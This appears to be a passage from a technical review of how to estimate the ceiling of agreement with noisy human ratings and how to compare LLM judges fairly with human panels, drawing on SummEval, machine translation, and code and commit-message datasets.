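An item with three ratings and a sample variance of 0.9 contributes 0.30 to the sum, while an item with 30 ratings and the same variance contributes 0.03. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. The method requires the individual ratings but not the raters' identities, and it assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

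The formula ignores which rater gave each score, so it counts differences in raters' severity as noise. That is correct when each item has its own raters, but it makes the estimate slightly too low when the same raters score every item. In the invented task, the estimate would be 0.87 instead of 0.89.

Nobody can observe a perfect judge, so Cumlin tested the estimate indirectly. If the reasoning is right, the correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels should equal the square of ρ-Perfect. Knowing of no public dataset with two complete rounds of ratings, Cumlin randomly split the raters in each of four datasets in half. The prediction in the table comes from only one half.

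| Dataset | Items | Average ratings per item | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC, speech quality | 4,974 | 8 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens, films | 1,349 | 74 | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS, speech quality | 20,100 | 18 | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP, emotional intensity of music | 60 | 57 | 0.499 | 0.502 |

The predictions are close except for SOMOS, where the gap disappeared when Cumlin split each clip's ratings instead of the raters. A standard intraclass correlation, which assumes that every item has the same number of ratings, gave 0.898 for MovieLens, far above the actual 0.728. Another common method correlates the averages from a random half of the raters with those from the whole panel. It gave 0.716 for SOMOS, where the two separate halves correlated at 0.297. Because the half is part of the whole, even purely random ratings would give a correlation of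 about 0.71 by this method.

A close match between the two halves of the split also cannot reveal biases in the pool of people, because both halves come from that pool and share its biases.

Cumlin then used the ceiling to examine DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how good a speech recording will sound to listeners. The test set had 2,500 clips with five ratings each.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
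|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Bursty distortions | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

The lower ceiling explains only part of the poor result on clips with bursts of distortion. If the model had still reached 92% of the ceiling, its correlation would have been 0.64 instead of 0.39. More ratings per clip would make the test more precise, but most of the shortfall seems to come from the model. This conclusion needs some caution, because a model with the same average error will have a lower correlation on clips whose true scores are close together.

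### Labels with two options

Many judges choose between two labels, such as safe and unsafe, or between two answers. In both cases, the rate at which people agree with each other gives only a range for the highest agreement a judge can reach.

Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose the first option for an item, and let $d = |2p - 1|$ be the lead of the majority. The lead is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they are unanimous. Two random people agree on the item with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals $(1 + d^2)/2$. The best fixed answer is the majority's, and it agrees with a random person with probability $(1 + d)/2$. Averaging over all items gives the agreement rate between people, $a$, and the ceiling for a judge, $c$:

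$$a = \frac{1 + \overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{1 + \overline{d}}{2}$$

Since $d$ lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than $d$ itself, so the average lead is at least $\overline{d^2}$, or $2a - 1$. This makes $c$ at least $a$. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the average lead is at most $\sqrt{2a - 1}$. Together these give

$$a \le c \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

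If two random people agree 73% of the time, the highest agreement a judge can reach with a random person is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across items. It is 73% if people are unanimous on 46% of the items and evenly split on the other 54%, because a judge can agree with only half the people on an evenly split item. It is 84% if every item divides people 84 to 16, because a judge can always side with the majority, while two random people disagree whenever exactly one of them is in the minority. The same range applies to the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on individual preference labels.

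In the MT-Bench votes, for example, two people agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded, which puts the ceiling for a judge between 81% and 89%. GPT-4 reached 85%, so it may have been at the ceiling or several points below it. Zheng and colleagues' own bound of 90%, based on the majority vote, is slightly above this range, perhaps because each person's vote also counted towards the majority.

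Narrowing the range takes more votes per item than researchers usually collect. When the two answers appear in random order, a third vote doesn't help, because the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often three people will be unanimous. At 73% agreement, three people would be unanimous on 59% of items in both of the extreme cases above. Four people would be unanimous on 53% of items in the first case and 50% in the second, so distinguishing the two cases would take many items with four votes each.

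A simpler bound applies with more than two labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that annotators' average accuracy against an unknown correct answer cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement, if annotators tend to be right on the same items. The agreement average includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which matters little in a large group. For 73% agreement, the bound is 85%, slightly looser than the 84% for two labels.

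All these figures are for agreement with one randomly chosen person. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which calculates the lowest possible error for emotion labels, treats agreement with a majority vote as a separate target. The difference can be large. If people split 84 to 16 on every item, the best fixed answer matches the majority of five random people 97% of the time. If people are either unanimous or evenly split on each item, it still matches only 73% of the time, because the majority on an evenly split item is random.

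### How more raters raise the ceiling

For average scores, the ceiling rises with the number of ratings per item. If a single rating has reliability $\rho_1$, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the ceiling against a mean of $k$ different people's ratings at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}}$$

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes a caption for a street photograph and uses the text to predict how safe the street would feel to a pedestrian. To test it, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs in Huddersfield, England, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had very low reliability, and two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

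Parkinson and colleagues split each photograph's raters into random halves, whose averages correlated at 0.356. They used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings, then took the square root to get a ceiling of 0.737. They also estimated a reliability of 0.138 for a single rating, based on the average of 7.4 ratings per photograph. The ceiling would then be about 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The 0.138 estimate is rough because most photographs had about five ratings, while sixteen had about 64. Using five ratings per photograph in the formula would give 0.18.

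The system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, just over a third of the ceiling. Correcting for attenuation raises it to 0.36, roughly what the system would reach with unlimited raters, so more ratings would not have produced a high correlation. A second version of the system, which had scored 44% higher on the benchmark used to develop it, did no better on these photographs, with a correlation of 0.250. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that a shared outside constraint limited both versions. Noise in the ratings cannot be the main constraint, since both versions were so far below the ceiling. Their other explanation, that both versions learned from only 49 photographs taken from a different country, is more convincing.

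The number of raters needed for a high ceiling depends on the task. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic ratings, estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.90, and so a ceiling of 0.95, would take about 14 raters per item when people rate items out of context and 25 to 29 when they rate them in context.

Some researchers instead report a leave-one-out correlation as the ceiling. They correlate each rater's scores with the average of all the other raters' scores, then average the results. This measures how well a typical rater predicts the consensus, so a good judge can exceed it. The square root of the intraclass correlation for the averaged ratings estimates the correlation a perfect judge would reach. In Uehara's data, the leave-one-out correlation was 0.62 and the estimate for a perfect judge was 0.99.

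Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) report both in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They asked 304 people how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given attribute, such as a chiselled jawline, and put the same questions to 16 language models. For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations with the average human ratings were mostly around or above the leave-one-out figure. These models predicted the average ratings about as well as a typical rater did, but may not have reached the highest correlation the data allow.

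Wan and colleagues point out that a judge can occasionally exceed even the intraclass ceiling in a finite sample, because the noise in the ratings may happen to favour it. Pieper and Voran (2026) derived the same square-root bound for tests of audio and video quality in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, and they say that no model should be able to exceed it consistently on new data. The bound does not apply to data that a model has trained on, since the model can memorise the noise along with the scores. A judge that exceeds the ceiling by a wide margin may therefore have been trained on the labels.

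### The panel and the items behind a ceiling

The ceiling also falls when the items are more alike, because their ratings are less reliable. The similar essays in the previous section had a five-rater coefficient of 0.50 instead of 0.80, so their ceiling would be 0.71 instead of 0.89. This probably explains why clean recordings had a lower ceiling than the full set in Cumlin's speech data.

How much the items vary also explains much of the difference in ceilings between the street photographs and the 18 quality tests that Pieper and Voran analysed. Those tests had ceilings between 0.86 and 0.99, and the lowest came from a test with only about 3.5 ratings per file. The listeners and viewers disagreed somewhat less than the pedestrians did, but the items differed more. Pieper and Voran used only tests that covered the whole scale from bad to excellent, and the files varied in quality at least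 twice as much as the photographs varied in perceived safety.

Changing the unit of analysis can have an even larger effect. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model judges on occupational tasks, workers' ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.093 when averaged by occupation and 0.731 when averaged by family of occupations. The corresponding ceilings are 0.30 and 0.85. The 0.30 ceiling is very uncertain, since the reported interval for the split-half correlation behind it would allow anything from about 0.14 to 0.40. The paper describes the 0.30 as dependent on assumptions and not as a universal limit.

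Finally, the ceiling is a limit on agreement with the average view of people like those on the panel, including any biases they share. Suppose that in the invented task 0.30 of the item component reflected the quality of the essays and 0.10 reflected the raters' shared preference for long essays, which was unrelated to quality. A judge that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would correlate at 0.77 with the five-rater mean. A judge that also copied the preference could reach 0.89. The ratings alone would not show that the lower-scoring judge measured quality better. A different panel might not share the preference, and two panels can each be reliable and still disagree with each other, as *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found with ratings of summaries.

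## Summary ratings: one judge, two human panels

How well a model judge agrees with people can depend almost entirely on whose ratings it is compared with. The clearest example comes from SummEval, a dataset of news summaries that two separate groups of people scored on the same qualities. Narayanan also had language models score the summaries. The largest model agreed fairly well with one group and hardly at all with the other, although both groups' average scores were reliable.

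### The two panels

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) had 16 automatic systems each summarize the same 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (how well the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed), and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important content).

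Three experts scored all the summaries. Two had written academic papers on summarization and one had written a senior thesis on it. Five crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also scored each summary. They had to have at least 10,000 approved tasks and live in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia. Both groups followed the same instructions, but the experts had a second round, in which they saw one another's first-round scores and reviewed any of their own that differed from a colleague's by more than two points.

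One summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Across the dataset, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two groups' average scores. They used only the expert scores to evaluate automatic metrics.

### How the judges compared with each panel

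Narayanan's judges were six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each judge's score was an average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. The table shows how the largest judge's scores correlate with each panel's average scores.

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
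|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did, so a weak judge does not explain the poor match with the crowd. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they were not scoring at random.

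Larger judges generally agreed more with the experts, but not with the crowd. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest, with a dip at 3 billion parameters. The correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 at every size.

All six judges belong to one model family, but other models show a similar gap. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 and the newer Qwen 3.5 on the same summaries. For coherence, the two judges had Krippendorff's alphas of 0.52 and 0.56 with the experts, and slightly below zero with the crowd. They also agreed much better with the experts than with the crowd on consistency and relevance. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had already found that the crowd's scores diverged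 from both the experts' scores and those of three other models.

Fluency was the exception for Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, whose alphas with the experts were −0.38 and −0.19. The alphas were negative largely because the judges usually scored lower than the experts, whose median fluency score was 5 for 86% of the summaries. The judges may have scored lower because their instructions penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Their rank correlations with the experts were still modestly positive, at 0.25 and 0.30.

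### Why a reliability check finds nothing wrong

For coherence, the average of the three experts' scores has a reliability of 0.79, and the average of the five crowdworkers' scores 0.83. The square-root ceilings are therefore 0.89 and 0.91, so both panels appear to be sound references. Correcting for noise raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, while its correlation with the crowd stays at 0.03. The judge would look useless to a researcher who had only the crowd's scores and fairly good to one who had only the experts' scores.

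Fabbri and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts in the first round, so a reliability check at that point would have favoured the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they rechecked their scores in a second round. Seeing one another's scores probably made their remaining errors more alike. Reliability formulas assume independent errors, so the experts' final reliability may be overstated.

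### Testing what the scores distinguish

Narayanan found the problem by asking how much of the variation in each panel's scores came from differences between the 16 systems. The statistic for this is eta squared, the share of the total variation that lies between group averages:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score of one summary, $\bar{x}$ is the average of all scores, and $\bar{x}_g$ is the average score of the $n_g$ summaries in group $g$. For systems, eta squared is 0 if every system has the same average, and 1 if systems differ but all summaries from the same system have the same score. Group averages differ by chance even when scores are random, so the expected value is then 15/1,599, or 0.009, for the 16 systems and 99/1,599, or 0.062, for the 100 articles.

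| Quality | Experts, by system | Crowd, by system | Experts, by article | Crowd, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.300 | 0.006 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| Consistency | 0.339 | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.155 |
| Fluency | 0.242 | 0.012 | 0.089 | 0.109 |
| Relevance | 0.179 | 0.012 | 0.232 | 0.152 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The experts' scores clearly depend on which system wrote the summary, while the crowd's scores vary by more than chance with the source article but not with the system. SummEval exists to compare summarization systems, so the system is the object of measurement. If the articles are treated as a random sample, these figures imply that the systems' average coherence scores have a reliability of about 0.98 when experts rate them and zero when the crowd does. A leaderboard based on the crowd's scores would therefore put the systems in a random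 order.

A rater who only counted words would easily pass this test, because summary length differs so much between systems that the eta squared for log length is 0.34, above the experts' average of 0.27. Passing therefore does not make scores valid, and the largest judge's average of 0.40 does not show that it judges summaries better than the experts do. Adjusting for length lowered that average only to 0.37, so length is not the main reason the judge's scores differ between systems.

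### What might explain the gap

The source article explains only a small part of the crowdworkers' agreement. For coherence, 83% of the variance in their average scores is reliable, but differences between articles account for about 7% after correcting for chance. Roughly three quarters of the variance therefore comes from reliable differences between individual summaries that neither the article nor the system explains.

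Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers let an overall impression of each summary influence all four scores. If this were the main cause of the gap between the crowd and the experts, their overall scores should still track each other, but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07. Summary length does not explain the gap either, since its correlation with the crowd's scores was below 0.09 for every quality.

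The experts also had a second round of rating, which the crowd did not. That round could explain why the experts agreed so well with one another, but it is less likely to explain why they agreed so little with the crowd, because it targeted only large discrepancies. Comparing the crowd's scores with the experts' first-round scores would test this.

A mistake in the data could also produce this pattern. If someone had matched the crowd's scores to the right articles but the wrong summaries, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and their scores would still vary by article, but any relation to the systems, summary length and the experts' scores would largely disappear. Narayanan's checks do not rule this out. Collecting new crowd scores for a few dozen summaries would probably show whether it happened. Training a model on the crowd's scores would also help, because the model could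 predict new scores well only if the crowd had responded to something in the text.

Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right, and warns against reading the result as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work. For consistency, however, there are good reasons to prefer the experts' scores. Some of the systems copy whole sentences from the article, so they rarely add false statements. The experts gave these systems average consistency scores of at least 4.97, while the lowest-scoring system that wrote its own sentences received 3.27. The crowd's scores did not separate the systems at all. No similar check exists for relevance, where experts and ordinary readers may reasonably want different things from a summary.

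### The panel as a hidden facet

In generalizability theory, the type of panel is a facet, just like the rater or the occasion. With $p$ for the type of panel, the score that rater $r$ gives to item $i$ is

$$X_{ipr} = \mu + \nu_i + \nu_p + \nu_{ip} + \text{effects of individual raters and noise}$$

$\nu_{ip}$ is the item-by-panel interaction, the part of an item's score that is stable within one type of panel but differs between types. A study with only one panel cannot separate it from $\nu_i$, the part that all panels share. Its analysis therefore counts both as real differences between items, which is why each of SummEval's panels looks reliable.

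Correcting the correlation between the two panels for noise gives an estimate of how much they share. For coherence, the result is 0.04 / √(0.79 × 0.83), or about 0.05. With both panels' scores on the same scale, about 5% of the stable variance is common to both and 95% is item-by-panel interaction. Adding more raters of the same kind does not reduce this interaction. Ten crowdworkers would have a reliability of about 0.91, but their average would correlate at only about 0.05 with the average of even a very large group of experts.

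Most validation studies use one human panel and so treat the panel facet as fixed. Their results apply only to panels of that kind, so "agreement with humans" is too broad a description.

### The same problem in machine translation

Researchers had seen experts and crowds disagree before language models were used as judges. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found that non-experts on Mechanical Turk could not reproduce the experts' ranking of summarization systems.

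In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in WMT 2020, a machine translation competition. They had professional translators mark every error in a set of human and machine translations and weight each error by its severity. For Chinese to English, the resulting ranking correlated negatively with the competition's own, which came from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers ranked one human translation last of nine, while the professionals placed it above every machine translation.

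Automatic metrics, which score a translation by formula or with a trained model, agreed more with the professionals' ranking than with the competition's. For Chinese to English, their average rank correlation was 0.44 with the professionals' ranking and 0.31 with the competition's. Narayanan's judge likewise agreed more with the experts.

The competition's crowdworkers had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so the method differed as well as the people. To keep the method the same, Freitag and colleagues also asked professionals and crowdworkers to score translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. In both language pairs, the professionals' scores produced almost the same ranking as the detailed error marking. The crowdworkers' ranking correlated with the error-based ranking at about 0.90 for English to German but only about 0.32 for Chinese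 to English. The choice of panel can therefore matter a great deal even when the method is the same, though how much depends on the material. Part of the gap may be noise, since each passage had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating.

### Other datasets with two groups of raters

Few datasets allow this comparison. Narayanan examined 13 and found that only SummEval had separate scores from two identifiable panels, enough raters per item and outputs from several systems.

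A newer study, *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), compares clinically trained raters with lay people. It examines chatbot replies to people in distress for three behaviours: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own view of events or of who was to blame. Two model judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. The agreement figures are quadratic-weighted kappas between each judge's scores and each group's average scores.

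| Behaviour | Judges and clinically trained raters | Judges and lay raters | Reliability of one lay rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.67–0.72 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.29 |
| Reframe | 0.65–0.71 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.27 |
| Endorse | 0.63–0.65 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.08 |

As with SummEval, the judges agreed more with the experts than with the lay panel, but here a reliability check would have flagged the lay panel. Each reply had about three lay ratings, which puts the ceilings at roughly 0.74 for soothing, 0.73 for reframing and 0.46 for endorsement. Noise could therefore explain most of the judges' low agreement with lay people on endorsement, but not on the other two behaviours. The lay and clinically trained panels also agreed more with each other than SummEval's panels did, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.53 between their average scores. The lay raters used an adapted version of the scoring instructions, so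 this study also doesn't fully separate the effects of the raters from those of the rating method.

Groups of raters can also differ only in severity, which correlations would not reveal. In DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, Narayanan found that demographic groups differed in how readily they called a conversation unsafe, but not in which conversations they flagged.

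## Code and commit messages: comparing a judge with humans on disputed items

SummEval's judges agreed with only one of the two panels. Even with a single panel, the way a researcher sets up the comparison can make a judge seem to match or beat people. This problem is worst on disputed items, where people's scores are far apart. Studies of code summaries and commit messages have tested whether the judges' apparent lead on such items is real.

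### Judges look best where people disagree

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, grouped items by how strongly people agreed about them and compared a judge's labels with people's within each group. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people had marked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled each item 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its label. Agreement figures in the rest of this section are Krippendorff's alphas unless stated otherwise.

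| People who chose the most common label | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items together | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Everyone | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| At least 80%, but not everyone | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Under 80% | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge was ahead of humans only on the disputed items and fell well short where everyone agreed, even though the top row suggests that it is as good as a person. A judge that tracked the majority would do best on the items with the clearest majority answer, and should have scored close to 1.00 on them. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create an illusion of human-level judging.

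They also showed that random labels can produce the same illusion. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-no question, their agreement on that item is zero. A coin toss always matches one of them, so random labels appear to match people's answers better than those answers match each other.

The comparison is instead biased against the judge on the unanimous items. Researchers selected these items because people agreed on them perfectly, so a single mistake puts the judge's agreement below the human level. Grouping items shows where a judge's agreement is low, but a fair comparison also needs a better human baseline.

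### Three ways to compare a judge with people

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, built such baselines for three software engineering datasets. A code summary describes what a piece of code does, and a commit message is the note a programmer attaches to a code change. For each dataset, they started with the judge an earlier study had reported as best.

| Items | Raters per item | Scale | Qualities scored | Judge |
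|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,163 code summaries | 3 | 1–5 | Content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
| 400 commit messages | 6 | 0–4 | How well they explain what changed, and why | GPT-4 |
| 124 code snippets | 9 | 1–5 | Readability | Mistral Large |

The usual method compares the judge with a pooled label, here the median human score, but compares people with one another. He and colleagues call the difference the raw gap:

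$$\text{raw gap} = \alpha_{\text{human, human}} - \alpha_{\text{judge, panel median}}$$

A negative gap favours the judge. The raw gap overstates how well the judge does, because a median is easier to match than a single person's score. Suppose five people give a commit message scores of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and a judge gives it 2. Two people differ by 1.6 points on average, while the judge is 1 point from the median, so the judge seems better than a person. But if we compare each person with the median of the other four, the average difference is 0.8 points, and the judge is slightly worse than a person.

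The matched gap applies this correction. It holds out each rater in turn and measures how well held-out raters agree with the rest of the panel:

$$\text{matched gap} = \alpha_{\text{held-out human, median of the others}} - \alpha_{\text{judge, panel median}}$$

The third measure, the pairwise gap, avoids pooling. It treats the judge as one more rater and subtracts the judge's average agreement with individual people from the average agreement between two people. In the example, the judge differs from individual raters by 1.4 points on average, so its lead over people shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.2.

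With three raters, the matched baseline helps less, because the median of the two remaining scores is just their average and is still noisy.

### How selecting disputed items favours the judge

Even the matched gap is biased when a researcher looks only at disputed items. Raters may disagree about an item because it is ambiguous or because one of them made a mistake. Selecting items on which those raters disagreed favors cases where their scores happened to be far apart, which lowers their measured agreement. The selection doesn't use the judge's scores, so it doesn't lower the judge's agreement in the same way, and a new human rater would have the same advantage.

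He et al. used two controls in this comparison. One, the split-panel control, needs at least six raters, so they applied it to the commit messages. Three raters determine which messages are disputed, and the other three provide the human baseline and the median for scoring the judge. He et al. averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the first three.

The human-only control replaces the judge with a person. The remaining raters determine which items are disputed and also serve as the baseline. If the person appears to beat them on those items, selecting items this way can be enough to produce such a lead.

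### Results by level of consensus

The table shows four of the criteria and includes content adequacy only for the Python summaries. High consensus means all raters gave the same score, except for readability, where it means at least five of the nine matched the median.

| Criterion and consensus | Items | People with each other | Held-out person with the others | Judge with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
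| Content adequacy, high | 183 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Content adequacy, partial | 318 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Content adequacy, low | 68 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| Commit "what", high | 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Commit "what", partial | 186 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Commit "what", low | 180 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Commit "why", high | 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Commit "why", partial | 115 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
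| Commit "why", low | 200 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Readability, high | 59 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Readability, partial | 56 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Readability, low | 9 | −0.02 | −0.40 | 0.08 |

GPT-4-turbo has a large lead of 0.43 on the disputed code summaries for both Python and Java, and the matched baseline does not remove it. In the human-only control, however, a human rater in the judge's place led by 0.39 for Python and 0.48 for Java. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.30 and 0.26 on the same summaries against the same two raters, so it did somewhat worse than an ordinary rater would have.

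On the disputed "why" scores, the choice of baseline explains most of GPT-4's lead. The lead falls from 0.24 with the raw gap to a statistically insignificant 0.06 with the matched gap, and to 0.03 in the split-panel control. With the pairwise gap, GPT-4 still has a small but significant lead of 0.07. GPT-4 is probably about as good as one of the volunteer raters at scoring "why" on these messages. It was clearly worse than the volunteers at judging whether a message says what changed, even on the disputed messages.

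Humans did better than the judge on every criterion when all items were included. The pairwise gaps ranged from 0.04 for "why" to 0.31 for the fluency of Java summaries, and only the gap for readability could plausibly be zero.

The perfect human agreement on the high-consensus items is partly an artefact of the grouping, so He and colleagues ran a further check that grouped the items without using the held-out person's ratings. Human agreement on the high-consensus commit messages fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both. For readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the high-consensus snippets halved to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The evidence that judges make mistakes on easy items is solid for commit messages and weak for readability.

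### Newer judges

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with three newer models, using the original studies' prompts. The table covers all items, whatever the level of consensus.

| Criterion | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
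| Conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Commit "what" | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit "why" | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Much stronger models are unlikely to understand commit messages less well than GPT-4 did. Their lower agreement with the human ratings is probably partly because the earlier studies chose the best of several judges and prompts by their agreement with these same ratings, which favours the original judges. Alpha is also lower when a judge is harsher than the panel, and a newer model may use the scale differently. Adding examples to the prompt doesn't reliably fix this, since the commit-message prompt already included some and the newer models still did worse than GPT-4 on "why".

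Two systems that combine several model verdicts, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, did no better overall, but on readability they scored 0.52 and 0.46, against 0.40 for a held-out person. CodeVisionary's lead was statistically significant in the stricter check. Outscoring one person is less impressive here because individual readability ratings are so noisy. With an alpha of 0.23 between raters, the square-root formula gives a maximum score of roughly 0.85 against a nine-person average, far above either system.

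He and colleagues also propose a summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge as close to individual people as they are to one another. It gives more weight to items people agree on, and none to items where they agree no better than random scores would. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on "what" and 0.87 on "why". Despite the measure's name, a judge without random errors could score above 1.

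### Fourteen studies in which models matched people

Nakamura and colleagues call models and people "observationally equivalent" at labelling tasks from political science, which seems to contradict these results. They took yes-no tasks from 14 studies and had 13 language models and three human coders label 100 texts from each. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

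Nakamura and colleagues compared the models with individual people, much as He and colleagues did for their pairwise gaps, so an unfair baseline cannot explain this result. But the two sets of findings are closer than the conclusions suggest. A model at 0.47 is 0.14 below the human figure, and several of the pairwise gaps are no larger than that. The human baseline was also fairly low. The three coders had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Yes-no labels also leave a judge less room to differ from people than a five-point scale does.

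They then tested whether texts that are hard for people are also hard for models. They counted a text as clear if two coders gave it the same label and ambiguous if they didn't, and used the third coder's label as the reference. In the higher-agreement tasks, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the ambiguous texts. This is good evidence that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement.

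When two coders give opposite labels, exactly one of them matches the third, so their average agreement with the third is 50% by construction. The models' 66% is higher for the same reason that a coin toss appeared to perform well in Elangovan and colleagues' simulation, so it is not evidence that the models beat people on the ambiguous texts.

The two studies are therefore largely compatible, because a model can find the same items difficult as people do and still make extra mistakes on items that people find easy. Nakamura and colleagues go further and see little reason to prefer attentive human coders on quality alone. That may be true for their tasks and coders, but not for most of the code and commit ratings.

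### A test for replacing human raters

A researcher who wants to save money may not need a judge as good as a person, only one that is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For each rater $j$, the researcher finds the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the remaining raters as $j$ is, $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which $j$ is at least as close as the judge, $\rho_j^{\text{human}}$. Ties count towards both. The judge beats rater $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

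$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

After a correction for running several tests, a judge that beats at least half the raters passes.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that on 100 items the rater is closer to the others on 18, the judge is closer on 8, and they tie on 74. The shares are 0.92 for the rater and 0.82 for the judge. Although the rater did better, the judge narrowly beats this rater before the correction if the allowance is 0.2, but not if it is 0.1. "Beating" a rater in this test therefore means being an acceptable substitute, and the larger allowance makes experts easier to replace than crowdworkers of the same accuracy.

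When Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, the results depended heavily on the size of the allowance. With an allowance below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset, and with an allowance above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset. At the suggested values and without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. Adding four scored examples let some models pass on SummEval, because the distribution of their scores moved closer to that of the experts' scores.

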